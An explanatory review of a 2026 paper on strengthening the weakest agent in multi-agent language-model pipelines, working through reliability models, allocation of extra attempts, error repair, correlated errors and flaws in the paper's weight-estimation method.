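# Do weak agents limit multi-agent AI pipelines? The April 2026 weak-link paper and the evidence around it

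## The April 2026 paper and the argument it makes

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instructed to do a particular job. Some agents can also use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task, and each agent's output goes to another agent or to the user. An agent's role is its job in the team. The agents form a pipeline when the output of one becomes the input of the next.

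In *Weak-Link Optimization for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Collaboration*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the least reliable agent in a pipeline limits what the whole team achieves, and that extra computation should go to that agent rather than to the strongest one. Their method, WORC, predicts which agent will be weakest on a given kind of task and allows it more attempts at its step than the other agents get.

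### A word problem in a four-agent pipeline

To demonstrate WORC, the authors built AgentChain, a simple pipeline in which four agents work in a fixed order. An invented word problem illustrates what each agent does. A bakery bakes 12 trays of 20 rolls, sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning, and packs the rest into bags of 8. How many full bags does it have?

The data collection agent goes first. Its job is to clarify what the question asks for, gather the relevant facts in a standard form, anticipate difficulties and check the quality of the result. In the bakery example, it would list the 12 trays, the 20 rolls on each, the share sold and the size of the bags, and note that the answer should be a number of full bags.

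The problem understanding agent receives this list along with the problem. It works out how the quantities relate and adds whatever the wording leaves implicit, such as limits on the answer's value. Here the bags hold the unsold quarter of the rolls, and a half-filled bag does not count, so the answer has to be a whole number, rounded down.

The step reasoning agent then produces several possible routes to the answer and selects the most consistent and complete one. One route might be to compute 240 rolls, take a quarter and divide by 8, and another might start from a quarter of 12 trays, which is 3 trays. Finally, the problem solving agent carries out the selected route, generates several candidate solutions and outputs one with its steps and reasons. Here, 60 divided by 8 is 7.5, so the bakery has 7 full bags.

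| Agent | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | the problem | a set of relevant facts |
| Problem understanding | the problem and the facts | a structured account of the problem |
| Step reasoning | the structured account | one selected line of reasoning |
| Problem solving | the selected line of reasoning | the answer, with steps and reasons |

Suppose the second agent mistakenly puts the sold rolls into the bags instead of the unsold ones. Even if the third agent's plan is orderly and the fourth agent's arithmetic is correct, the answer will be 22. In the paper's chain, only the first two agents receive the original problem. The third works from the second agent's account and the fourth from the third agent's plan, so neither has much to check an earlier mistake against.

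AgentChain is one of the simplest possible pipelines, and many systems in use are structured differently. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a developer guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes two common structures. In the first, a lead agent divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and assembles the results. For example, to review a proposed software change, the lead agent might have one agent look for security holes, another check whether the tests cover the new code, and others examine style and architecture. The lead agent is a planner (many authors write "orchestrator"), and the other agents are workers, also called executors, solvers or sub-agents in the literature.

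In the second arrangement, one agent produces a draft and another reviews it. For example, a worker writes a reply to a customer's support request, and a checker (also called a critic or verifier) compares it with the product documentation and the company's tone guidelines. The checker sends the reply back with specific complaints until it passes or the loop reaches a set limit. Anthropic warns that a checker without explicit criteria will approve whatever it receives.

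In these terms, AgentChain has four workers and no planner, because its designers fixed the division of labour in advance. Two more agents are checkers. One scores the workers' outputs while the authors identify the weak agent, and the other picks the best output when a worker makes several attempts.

Multi-agent systems are expensive to run. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, they typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a single agent does on an equivalent task. The extra tokens come from giving several agents the same background material, from messages between agents, and from the summaries they write at each handover. Further attempts add to the expense, so a developer has good reason to ask which agent should make them.

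### The authors and their claim

Haoyu Bian and six co-authors posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 17 April 2026. Bian, Chaoning Zhang, Jiaquan Zhang, Xingyao Li and Yang Yang work at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu, Yuanfang Guo at Beihang University in Beijing, and Wei Dong at Xi'an University of Architecture and Technology. As of early December 2026, the paper seems to have no journal or conference version and no public code.

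The April 2026 paper criticises current research for concentrating on "enhancing high-capability agents or suppressing unreliable outputs" and paying less attention to finding and strengthening the agents that limit performance. To enhance a high-capability agent, a developer might give the best reasoning agent a better prompt or more time. Suppressing unreliable outputs mostly means voting and debate. In majority voting, several agents answer the same question and the most common answer wins. In debate, agents read and criticise one another's answers over several rounds before settling on one.

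Bian and colleagues conclude that compensating for weak links, "rather than reinforcing strengths alone", makes multi-agent systems more robust. The word "alone" leaves room for doing both. But when attempts are limited, giving one to the weakest agent means another agent goes without it, and their advice favors the weakest agent.

On six benchmarks, ranging from school mathematics to questions about long documents, AgentChain averaged 82.2% with WORC and 77.4% without it. All the agents in that comparison ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the weak agent differed from the others only in its instructions and its place in the chain. The experiments therefore did not test a smaller or cheaper model working among better ones.

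### The argument in steps

A gain of nearly five points is evidence that the method helped this pipeline. Whether it helped for the reason the authors give is a separate matter, and depends on an argument that they spread over their introduction and their survey of earlier work. They do not number its premises, but it runs like this:

1. The agents in a team differ in reliability.
2. One agent's errors carry through to the final answer.
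3. Voting and debate do not remove those errors.
4. It is possible to identify the weakest agent in advance.
5. Therefore the best use of extra computation is to give it to the weakest agent.

The authors treat the first premise as an observation that needs little defence. They describe weak agents as the underperforming members of a team, whose inaccurate reasoning and error-prone outputs make the whole team less reliable. This is plausible even when every agent runs on the same model, because some jobs are harder than others. In the bakery problem, copying out four numbers is easier than noticing that a half-filled bag does not count. It is less obvious how to compare the reliability of two agents that do different jobs, and the argument requires such a comparison to identify the weakest agent.

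The authors describe two mechanisms for the second premise. Errors can accumulate along a chain, as in the answer of 22 bags. In teams that decide by agreement, wrong contributions from less capable agents can drag down the joint decision or bias it in one direction. The authors say only that a bad output "may propagate errors downstream". A later agent that notices an inconsistency can repair it, and a mistake does no harm if the final answer doesn't depend on it. How often errors survive to the end is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies with how much of the original problem the later agents can see.

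The paper supports its third premise by citing faults that earlier researchers have reported. Majority voting gives an unreliable agent as much weight as a reliable one. Self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer wins, reinforces a mistake when the repeated answers share the same faulty reasoning. Debate can go wrong when a misleading argument dominates. Systems that weight agents differently often fix those weights once, although an agent's performance changes from task to task. A caption in the paper says that voting and debate "mitigate but do not eliminate" the influence of weak agents. WORC itself ends each step by selecting among several outputs, which the paper calls voting, so its objection is to methods that treat all agents alike rather than to voting in general.

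The fourth premise contains most of what is new in the paper. A developer can find which agent caused a team's failures by running the team many times and studying them, but must repeat this work for every new kind of task. WORC instead predicts the weakest agent by comparing a sample of the new task with tasks on which the authors have already estimated each agent's contribution. If these predictions were no better than chance, the extra attempts would go to an arbitrary agent, and any improvement would come only from the additional computation.

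Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because it also requires that extra attempts improve the weakest agent's output, and improve the final answer more than the same attempts would elsewhere in the team. If an agent is weak because its step is too hard for the underlying model, five attempts could produce the same error five times. Bian and colleagues' own criticism of self-consistency applies with some force to their method, which also samples repeatedly from a single agent, though later attempts see the earlier ones. The most direct test would give the strongest agent the same number of attempts and compare the results. Bian and colleagues compare their allocation with an even split and with a fixed rule that favours the two lowest-ranked agents, but do not run that test.

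### Liebig's barrel

The authors took the weakest-link principle from engineering as a starting point, rather than deriving it from experiments on language models. They call it the "Buckets Effect" and say that reliability engineers, production planners and designers of fault-tolerant computer systems have adopted it widely.

The idea is older than any of those fields. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, trace it to Liebig's law of the minimum in agricultural chemistry, which Carl Sprengel developed and Justus von Liebig popularised in the nineteenth century. Under this law, the scarcest nutrient, relative to what a plant needs, limits growth, so a farmer whose soil lacks phosphorus gains nothing by adding nitrogen. The law is usually illustrated with a barrel whose staves are of unequal length, which holds water only up to the top of the shortest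 one. Writers on management and education later applied this image to groups of people, though Xu and colleagues observe that the discussion has mostly stayed qualitative. Agronomists have criticised the law as an account of crop yields.

The barrel analogy fits a team of agents imperfectly. A good checker can catch a worker's mistake, but staves can't repair one another. Also, a barrel holds no more water if any stave but the shortest is lengthened. Bian and colleagues move from this analogy to the claim that the reliability of a line of reasoning depends on "the compounded reliability of its components", without noting the difference. If reliabilities compound, improving any agent raises the result at least a little, so the case for concentrating on the weakest agent depends on how much more the result rises when that agent improves.

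The April paper was also not the first to apply the weakest-link idea to language models. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Entropy-Based Understanding Assessment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) had already described weak agents as the main bottleneck in mixed teams, whose members run on different models. It defines a weak agent as one that runs on a less capable model. By that definition, AgentChain would have no weak agents.

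## What makes an agent weak, and when a weak agent limits the whole

Researchers use "weak agent" to mean different things. In a mixed team, it usually means the agent on the least capable model. In a single-model team like AgentChain, it can mean the agent with the hardest job, since jobs differ in difficulty. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o reached only 70.17% accuracy at the planning stage of web tasks, so nearly 30% of the tasks had failed before the later stages began.

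"Weak agent" can also mean the agent whose mistakes harm the team's result most. Only this property makes an agent a bottleneck, meaning that improving it would raise the whole pipeline's result more than the same improvement to any other agent. Bian and colleagues don't separate the meanings. They call the agents they want to reinforce "performance-limiting", as if unreliable agents always limited the team.

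### A bad checker and a good planner

A checker that catches only four in ten of a worker's mistakes does its job badly, but it isn't a bottleneck if the worker ignores its comments. In that case, a checker that caught nine in ten would not change the result.

Ignored warnings seem to be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the run's record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which a warning worked. A language model did the annotation.

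Suppose a planner is right 90% of the time and a worker 80%. An automatic test catches each of the worker's mistakes, and the worker gets one more try, so it succeeds on 96% of correctly planned tasks and the team succeeds on 86.4% of all tasks. Raising the planner's reliability to 95% would lift the team to 91.2%, while raising the worker's to 85% would lift it only to 88.0%. The planner is the bottleneck even though it is the more reliable agent, because nothing checks the plan.

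A developer can look for the bottleneck by replacing one agent's output with a correct one and measuring how much the final result improves. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) did this for a body-tracking stage that agents performed badly. Even with perfect tracking data, the final stage still failed in every trial, so fixing the tracking stage alone would not have improved the final result. *CAFE* (2026) describes a more systematic procedure, which varies several components over a balanced set of runs and estimates their effects individually and in combination.

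### The minimum model and the product model

Two simple models describe how a team's reliability depends on its members' reliability. In the minimum model, illustrated by Liebig's barrel, the team performs exactly as well as its weakest member. Improving any other member does not improve the team's performance.

In the product model, the team's success rate is its members' success rates multiplied together. Suppose that each agent in a chain makes mistakes independently of the others and that any single mistake ruins the final answer. If agent i succeeds with probability pi, the chain succeeds with probability

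P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn.

If agent i improves by a small amount d, its factor rises from pi to pi + d and the other factors stay the same. The chain's success rate rises from P to P × (pi + d) / pi, which equals P + d × P/pi. Each point of improvement to agent i therefore adds P/pi points to the chain's success rate. P is the same for every agent, so a given improvement helps most at the weakest agent, where pi is smallest, though it helps at any agent.

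Reliability engineers call this quantity Birnbaum importance. In Rausand's two-component example in *System Reliability Theory*, each component's importance equals the other's reliability, so the less reliable component is more important.

Under the product model, a chain of four agents with success rates of 0.95, 0.95, 0.70 and 0.95 succeeds 60.0% of the time. Adding five points to the weakest agent's rate raises this to 64.3%, while adding five points to a strong agent's rate raises it to 63.2%. The difference is smaller than the barrel image suggests. A point at the weakest agent is worth 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36 times, as much as a point at a strong one. If it costs one and a half times as much, improving a strong agent is a better use of the developer's money.

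The weakest agent has much more room to improve. A strong agent can gain at most five points, whereas perfecting the weakest agent would raise the chain to 85.7%. In practice, this room matters more than the ratio of 1.36, because methods such as extra attempts remove a share of an agent's errors rather than adding a fixed number of points.

When Xu and colleagues weakened several members of a simulated software team, the product model described the results better than the minimum model did.

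### Dividing four extra attempts

Suppose the developer can add four extra attempts in total, and a perfect selector picks a correct output whenever there is one. An agent then fails only if all its attempts fail. If the attempts are independent, an agent with m attempts, including the original, succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. An agent that receives all four extra attempts has m = 5.

| Change to the chain | Product model | Minimum model |
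|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Five points more for the weakest agent | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Five points more for one strong agent | 63.2% | 70.0% |
| All four extra attempts to the weakest | 85.5% | 95.0% |
| One extra attempt to each agent | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Two to the weakest, one each to two others | 92.0% | 95.0% |

Under the product model, giving every extra attempt to the weakest agent is the worst of the three ways to divide them, because each further attempt at the same step helps less than the one before. The weakest agent's first extra attempt raises its success rate from 70% to 91%, which multiplies the chain's success rate by 1.30. A second raises the agent's rate to 97.3% and multiplies the chain's by another 1.069. A third would multiply the chain's rate by only 1.019, because few failures remain to prevent. A strong agent's first extra attempt raises its success rate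 from 95% to 99.75%, which multiplies the chain's by 1.05.

The best plan assigns each attempt where it adds the most value. The first two attempts go to the weakest agent and the next two to strong agents. A fifth would go to the remaining strong agent, and a sixth to the weakest again.

Even under the minimum model, there is no reason to give all four attempts to the weakest agent. After two extra attempts, its success rate is 97.3%, so it is no longer the weakest, and the other agents limit the team's success rate to 95%.

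Long before language models, engineers studied a similar problem: which parts of a machine should have spares. Boland reports a 1992 theorem on a series system, which fails as soon as any component fails. If an engineer has one spare that works equally well anywhere, backing up the weakest component is always best. Unlike such a spare, a second attempt by an unreliable agent is itself unreliable. But one extra attempt multiplies an agent's success rate p by 2 − p, which is largest for the weakest agent, so giving that agent the extra attempt is still best. With several spares, *Optimal allocation of active spares in series systems* shows that a balanced allocation beats one that gives more spares to the stronger components.

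The general problem is newer for language models. *AgentTTS* (2025) formulates it for multi-stage tasks, where the developer chooses both a model and a share of the computation for each stage. WORC keeps the models fixed and divides only the attempts.

This arithmetic treats pi as a fixed property of an agent, which it often isn't. In a pipeline that retrieves documents, ranks them and then writes an answer, the writer does better when the retriever finds better documents. *Atlas* (2026) notes that a developer choosing a model for each stage can estimate the pipeline's total delay by adding the stages' delays, but can't work out its accuracy from separate measurements of each stage, because a stage's accuracy depends on the models chosen for earlier stages.

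### When later agents repair mistakes

In the product model, every mistake reaches the final answer. If later agents repair a share r of the weakest agent's mistakes, its effective success rate in the example becomes 0.70 + 0.30r. With half the mistakes repaired, that rate is 85%, and the chain succeeds 72.9% of the time. Raising the weakest agent's success rate before repairs from 70% to 75% then adds 2.1 points to the chain's success rate, while raising a strong agent's by five points adds 3.8.

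Once later agents repair more than a fifth of the weakest agent's mistakes, a one-point improvement to a strong agent starts to help more than the same improvement to the weakest agent, even though the weakest agent still makes six times as many mistakes. Because this threshold is low, the repair rate is one of the most important things to know about a pipeline.

*Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured repair in a chain similar to AgentChain. The chain's four agents extract the facts from a school mathematics problem, set up the calculation, carry it out and format the answer. The researchers forced the first agent to pass on a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer, and tested the chain on 120 problems with each of four small open models.

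When each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, the Qwen3-14B chain kept 37% of its fault-free accuracy. When all three later agents also saw the original problem, it kept 69%. The same change raised the figure for Phi-4 from 23% to 71%. Most of the improvement came from showing the problem to the agent directly after the mistake. Showing the agents the problem with its words blanked out produced almost no improvement, so the benefit came from the content rather than from a longer prompt. The results on the smallest Llama model provide little evidence about repair, because that chain solved only 20% of the problems even without the fault.

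If Bu and colleagues' results carry over to AgentChain, the second agent can repair many of the first agent's mistakes because it sees the original problem. The last two agents do not see the problem, so the second agent's own mistakes will usually go uncorrected. The second agent would therefore be a more likely bottleneck than the first, even if the two were equally reliable.

The same condition applies to checkers. When Bu and colleagues added an inspector to the chain, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher if the inspector could see the original problem. On the two Qwen models, the inspector changed no outcomes when it could not see the problem. It was limited by this lack of access, though a better model might have helped somewhat.

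Passing everything along is not always best, though. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that share their full working with agents that send short summaries, across five benchmarks and three models. Summaries helped when they kept what the next agent needed, particularly with weaker models, which cope badly with irrelevant text. When summaries dropped something important, later agents could not recover it, and this hurt the stronger models more.

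### Mistakes that agents share

Agents on the same model may fail on the same problems, which would break the assumption of independence. In a plain chain, shared failures raise the success rate. If the three strong agents in the example fail only on problems where the weakest agent also fails, the chain succeeds whenever the weakest does, 70% of the time instead of 60%. This is the minimum model, and improving a strong agent in such a chain does not raise its success rate.

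Real chains probably lie between these two cases. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that when errors are positively associated, meaning roughly that one agent's failure makes another's more likely, a chain succeeds at least as often as the product model predicts. Errors can be positively associated even when agents use different models. Two models that both solve easy problems and both fail on hard ones will agree more often than independent models would, even if neither influences the other (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026).

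Agents' errors appear to be more strongly correlated when the agents share a model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of forecasting agents on the same model had a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for agents on different models, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. These agents all answered the same questions, so the figures may not apply to a pipeline, where agents have different jobs and may share fewer errors. Using different models is only a partial remedy, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from different companies also share errors, though less than models from the same company do.

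Shared mistakes do harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's errors. If a checker misreads a word problem the same way the worker did, it will approve the wrong answer, and the repair rate will fall.

### Attempts that repeat the same mistake

Extra attempts also help less when an agent repeats its mistakes. Suppose two thirds of each agent's failures fall on problems it never gets right, and the rest are bad luck. The weakest agent then can't exceed 80%, however many attempts it makes.

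With the same four extra attempts and a perfect selector, giving the weakest agent all four now raises the chain from 60.0% to 68.6%. Giving two to the weakest and one each to two others raises it to 70.8%, and giving one to each agent raises it to 71.1%. The even split is now best by a small margin, and all the gains are much smaller than before. Seeing its earlier attempts, as in WORC, might help an agent try something different or lead it to repeat the same mistake.

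An agent whose failures nearly all repeat should get no extra attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) compares how different fields divide a limited number of attempts among problems rather than agents. Fields that build on classical allocation theory give attempts to the problems where they add most and set hopeless ones aside. Methods for language models have tended to give more attempts to the hardest problems, which risks wasting them on hopeless ones. Advice to reinforce the weakest agent carries the same risk if nobody checks whether the agent can improve.

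*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) contains a theorem on when repetition does work. If the correct output at every step of a chain is more likely than any particular wrong one by some fixed margin, sampling each step repeatedly and taking the most common output can make the whole chain as reliable as desired. The number of samples needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. But if a wrong output is the most likely one, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it.

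### An imperfect selector

A selector, whether a person or a program, also has to choose among the attempts. Suppose the weakest agent makes two attempts. Both are correct 49% of the time, and exactly one is correct 42% of the time, so the choice matters only in that 42% of cases. A perfect selector gives a success rate of 91%. One that picks the correct output four times out of five gives 82.6%, and one that picks at random gives 70%, the same as a single attempt. If the selector prefers confident or well-written mistakes to correct outputs, a second attempt lowers the success rate.

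With the selector that is right four times out of five, one extra attempt for each agent brings the chain to 77.4% instead of 90.3%. The selector in WORC is another agent with a scoring prompt, so it may well misjudge the same outputs the workers get wrong. The selector could then be the bottleneck, and a developer who looked only at the four workers would miss it.

In other systems, the selector already works well. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a visual-puzzle pipeline whose selector achieved about 95% of the score possible with a perfect selector. The researchers predicted that improving the selector would add little and that a wider range of candidate answers would help. They redesigned the pipeline so it could start a new search when its current line of reasoning failed, and accuracy rose by nearly ten points.

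### What theorists have proved about chains

Several results give general limits on a chain's reliability. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the product model to reasoning steps. If steps fail independently, each at most 5% of the time, a chain of five steps fails up to 22.6% of the time, and a chain of 20 up to 64.2%. To keep the failure rate at or below 10%, a developer can allow at most two steps without a check.

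*Raven* (2026) shows that a chain's failure rate can't exceed the sum of its steps' failure probabilities, each calculated given that all earlier steps succeeded. This bound holds even if the failures aren't independent. In the example above, it guarantees a success rate of at least 55%, provided the four failure rates apply when all earlier steps have succeeded. Repair by later agents can only raise the success rate.

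Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) prove in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that a network of agents in which messages only flow forward can never do better, on average, than a single decision maker that receives the same information and makes the best possible use of it. Agents that only pass along and rework the same evidence can't create new information about the answer.

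Their second result concerns handovers. Suppose the final agent must give a probability for each possible answer and is scored by logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the correct answer a low probability. The total loss along a chain is then the sum of the information about the correct answer lost at each handover. A handover can preserve this information or lose some of it, but can't add any. The weak link here is a message rather than an agent, and a better model at the receiving end can't restore what the message left out.

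Ao and colleagues also prove that an agent can't raise this ceiling by rereading and criticizing the existing material, but that a test or an outside source can raise it. In one of their experiments, a planner solved five of eight service-scheduling problems. A reviewer with the same reports also solved five, and a reviewer that could consult the original records solved all eight.

They tested the effect of handovers using 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own, 43.5% through a relay of three agents and 22.5% through a relay of five, which is no better than guessing. AgentChain's handovers clearly lose far less, given its benchmark results.

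These theorems compare a team with an ideal decision maker, and real models fall short of that ideal. A model can overlook evidence that a second look may catch, so a team can outperform one real agent without contradicting the proof. The theorems also don't rank the agents in a team by how much an extra attempt from each would help. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still lists among its open questions a theory of when pipelines are more or less reliable than their components.

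## How the paper finds the weakest agent

WORC gives each agent in the pipeline a numerical weight and treats the agent with the lowest weight as the weak one. A search sets the weights for tasks WORC already has examples of, and a small neural network predicts them for new tasks.

### Searching for weights

A swarm search tries several candidate solutions at once and moves them toward the best ones found so far. Bian and colleagues use three versions: particle swarm optimisation, grey wolf optimisation and a newer method named after the hippopotamus, which produced their main results. They simplify all three, so the differences between the methods matter little here.

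In AgentChain, a candidate is a set of four weights, one per agent. The candidate (0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.30) would mark the third agent as weak. At each iteration the program changes every candidate by a step with three parts:

step = C1 × (its own best − its current position) + C2 × (the group's best − its current position) + C3 × (a random point − its current position).

The constants set the strength of each pull, and the random point keeps the candidates from settling too early. After each step, the program limits each weight to between 0.05 and 1, then rescales the four to sum to 1.

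The search uses only five candidates, three iterations and ten example problems from each benchmark. Accuracy on ten problems could hardly separate the candidates, because one more correct answer raises it by ten percentage points. AgentChain is right 81% of the time on the MATH benchmark, and at that rate the standard error on ten problems is about 12 points. The search therefore depends heavily on finer scores from an agent called EvalAgent.

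### EvalAgent's ratings

EvalAgent is a language model with a scoring prompt. It rates each agent's output for logical rigour, accuracy and coherence, and the authors also use it to compare outputs with the standard answers. The program divides each agent's rating by the sum of all the ratings, and the search uses the resulting shares to adjust the weights. If EvalAgent rates the four agents 4, 2, 5 and 5 on the bakery problem, their shares are 0.25, 0.125, 0.3125 and 0.3125, so the search lowers the second agent's weight.

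To test EvalAgent's ratings, Bian and colleagues drew 100 agent outputs from runs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Human experts rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 without seeing EvalAgent's scores. Bian and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Disagreements count in proportion to the square of the gap between the two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Kappa was 0.78 on GSM8K and 0.72 on HotpotQA, which is good agreement for a task like this.

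The weak-link paper infers that EvalAgent captures the agents' "true marginal contributions", but that doesn't follow, because the experts judged how good each output was and nobody measured how much the final answer depended on it. The figures also pool four different jobs, so EvalAgent could still be systematically harsher than the experts on one of them.

Ratings are hard to compare across agents with different jobs. A list of facts contains little reasoning to rate for rigor, and it can't match a standard answer as a finished solution can. Agents can also inherit mistakes from earlier agents. If the second agent puts the sold rolls into the bags, the fourth agent will correctly calculate 22 from a faulty plan. A scorer that compares outputs with the right answer will then mark the fourth agent down for the second agent's mistake.

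A low weight may therefore mean that an agent works badly, that its job is hard, that it received bad input, or that the scoring prompt undervalues the job's output. Another attempt by the same agent helps in only some of these cases.

Bian and colleagues also report that the three searches rank the agents in largely the same order, and they take this as evidence that WORC identifies weak agents reliably. But all three searches rely on EvalAgent's ratings, so a bias in the ratings would skew all three in the same way. The agreement is good evidence only that the choice of search matters little. Bian and colleagues don't say in their discussion which of the four jobs came out weakest on which benchmark, so readers can't check the rankings against common sense.

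### Do the weights change any answers?

The paper defines the best weights as those that maximise f(X), the pipeline's accuracy on the example problems with weights X. This definition is meaningful only if changing the weights changes the pipeline's answers. The main text doesn't describe how that could happen during the search. The agents run, EvalAgent rates their outputs, and the ratings adjust the weights. AgentChain's four workers do different jobs in sequence, so they don't take a vote that the weights could affect.

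If the weights don't affect the answers, f is the same for every X apart from random variation between runs, so only the ratings can guide the search. The weights then summarize those ratings. A developer could probably get a similar summary without a swarm by averaging each agent's ratings over the ten problems.

The weights do affect the pipeline later, when WORC uses them to distribute extra attempts, and the search may apply the same rule. But under that rule, agents with lower weights get more attempts, so the best weights would be low wherever extra attempts help most. Such a search would look for the bottleneck directly, which is what a developer wants, but it would need far more than ten problems. It would also contradict the paper's explanation that accuracy rises when an agent that contributes a lot gets a higher weight.

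### Why a weight is not a marginal contribution

Bian and colleagues state that, at the optimum, each agent's weight reflects the agent's marginal contribution, ∂f/∂xj, which is the rise in accuracy per small increase in that weight. This claim is wrong even if f does depend on the weights.

Because the weights sum to 1, one can rise only if another falls. Suppose that moving a little weight from agent A to agent B would raise accuracy. Then the current weights are not the best ones. At the best weights no such move helps, in either direction, so A and B must have the same marginal value. In symbols, there is a single number λ such that

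∂f/∂xj = λ

for every agent whose weight is not at a bound. An agent at the floor of 0.05 may have a lower marginal value, since the search cannot take any more weight away from it. All the agents above the floor share the same value, however much their weights differ.

For example, the function f = 0.4 ln x1 + 0.3 ln x2 + 0.2 ln x3 + 0.1 ln x4 is easy to solve, though it isn't a realistic accuracy function. Its best weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At those weights, the first agent's marginal value is 0.4/0.4 = 1, and the fourth agent's is 0.1/0.1 = 1. The weights equal the agents' coefficients in the formula but don't measure their marginal contributions.

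WORC would also work badly if its weights measured true marginal contribution. Under the product model, a given improvement helps most when it is made to the least reliable agent. That agent would therefore have the highest weight, and WORC would give it the fewest extra attempts. The method makes sense only if a weight measures the quality of an agent's work. Elsewhere the paper does interpret the weights this way, saying that a lower value "indicates poorer performance of that agent". That interpretation is defensible, but it relies on the ratings, which can be distorted.

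### Predicting the weights for a new task

To apply the weights to a task it has not searched, WORC first builds a task signature, a list of numbers that describes the task. It draws a small sample of problems without their answers, as many as the search used. An embedding model turns each problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and WORC averages these lists. It then adds four statistics:

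- the average length of the problems
- how much their length varies
- the average number of named entities
- the share of the text made up of arithmetic signs and words such as "if" and "because".

A neural network with two layers takes the signature and outputs a weight for each agent. The authors train it on pairs of signatures and weights from the search, minimising the squared error

L = Σk ‖ŵk − wk*‖²,

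where wk* is the set of weights that the search found for task k and ŵk is the network's prediction.

This loss doesn't specifically reward identifying the weakest agent. Suppose the search found (0.24, 0.26, 0.25, 0.25), so that the first agent is weakest. Predicting (0.26, 0.24, 0.25, 0.25) would pick the wrong agent, with a squared error of only 0.0008. Predicting (0.10, 0.40, 0.25, 0.25) would pick the right agent, but with an error 49 times as large. However, a wrong choice between two nearly equal agents does little harm, and the exaggerated prediction would distort the division of attempts.

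The signature doesn't describe the agents, so it has the same value whether the pipeline runs on GPT-4o or a much weaker model, and whether the second agent's prompt is good or bad. A developer who changes a model or a prompt would have to run the search again or assume the same jobs are still the weak ones.

The weak-link paper tests the two parts of the signature separately. WORC averaged 79.9% across the six benchmarks with the embedding alone, 80.0% with the four statistics alone, and 82.2% with both. Giving every agent one extra attempt, with no prediction, also averaged 80.0%, so on this evidence neither part alone is better than using no prediction. On MMLU-CF, a test of general knowledge, using only one part may be worse than giving no extra attempts. The embedding alone scored 69.5% and the statistics alone 67.6%, while AgentChain without extra attempts scored 70.3%.

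These averages may be wrong. The six scores for the embedding alone average 79.7%, not 79.9%. The statistics alone scored lower than the embedding alone on the five benchmarks other than MATH, so to average 80.0% they would need 89.7% on MATH, where the full signature scored only 87.0%. One of the numbers is probably a misprint, and the claim that each half is equally useful depends on it.

Bian and colleagues also trained the network on one dataset and tested it on another. Training on GSM8K gave 86.3% on MATH, compared with 87.0% in the regular setup. Across six such pairs, the score dropped by between 0.3 points (trained on MATH, tested on GSM8K) and 2.2 points (trained on LongBench, tested on HotpotQA). These results are the paper's best evidence that WORC can handle a new task, since in the main experiments the search had already used ten problems from each benchmark. None of the pairs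 goes from mathematics to questions about documents, where the weak job seems most likely to change.

It is less clear that the signature is responsible for this result. If each dataset supplies one set of weights, a network trained only on GSM8K has seen a single target, and nothing in its training would lead it to predict anything else. The result would then mean that GSM8K's weights also work well on MATH, perhaps because the same job is weak in both. A developer could then fix the weak agent once for all mathematics tasks. The result is also hard to reconcile with the test of the signature's parts, in which removing four statistics lowered the MATH score to 84.0%, a bigger loss than training on the wrong dataset caused.

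### Asking the agents how confident they are

None of these tests strengthens each agent in turn to see whether WORC picked the right one. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, ran a test of that sort on a different method, which looks for what they call the critical agent. Each agent reports its confidence in its answer. If the team's final answer to a problem is right, the agent earns its confidence c as points, with c on a scale from 0 to 1. If the final answer is wrong, it earns 1 − c. Over a set of problems R, agent i's score is

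Ii = Σr∈R [Qr × ci + (1 − Qr) × (1 − ci)],

where Qr is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent with the lowest total is the one to upgrade.

The researchers tested the method on a team of three solvers, one running on a Llama model, one on a GPT model and one on a Gemini model. The problems came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They used the method to choose which solver to upgrade when all three ran on the cheap versions of their models, and which to downgrade when all three ran on the strong versions. They then measured every option and found that the method had picked the best one both times. Random guessing would have got both right one time in nine, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence.

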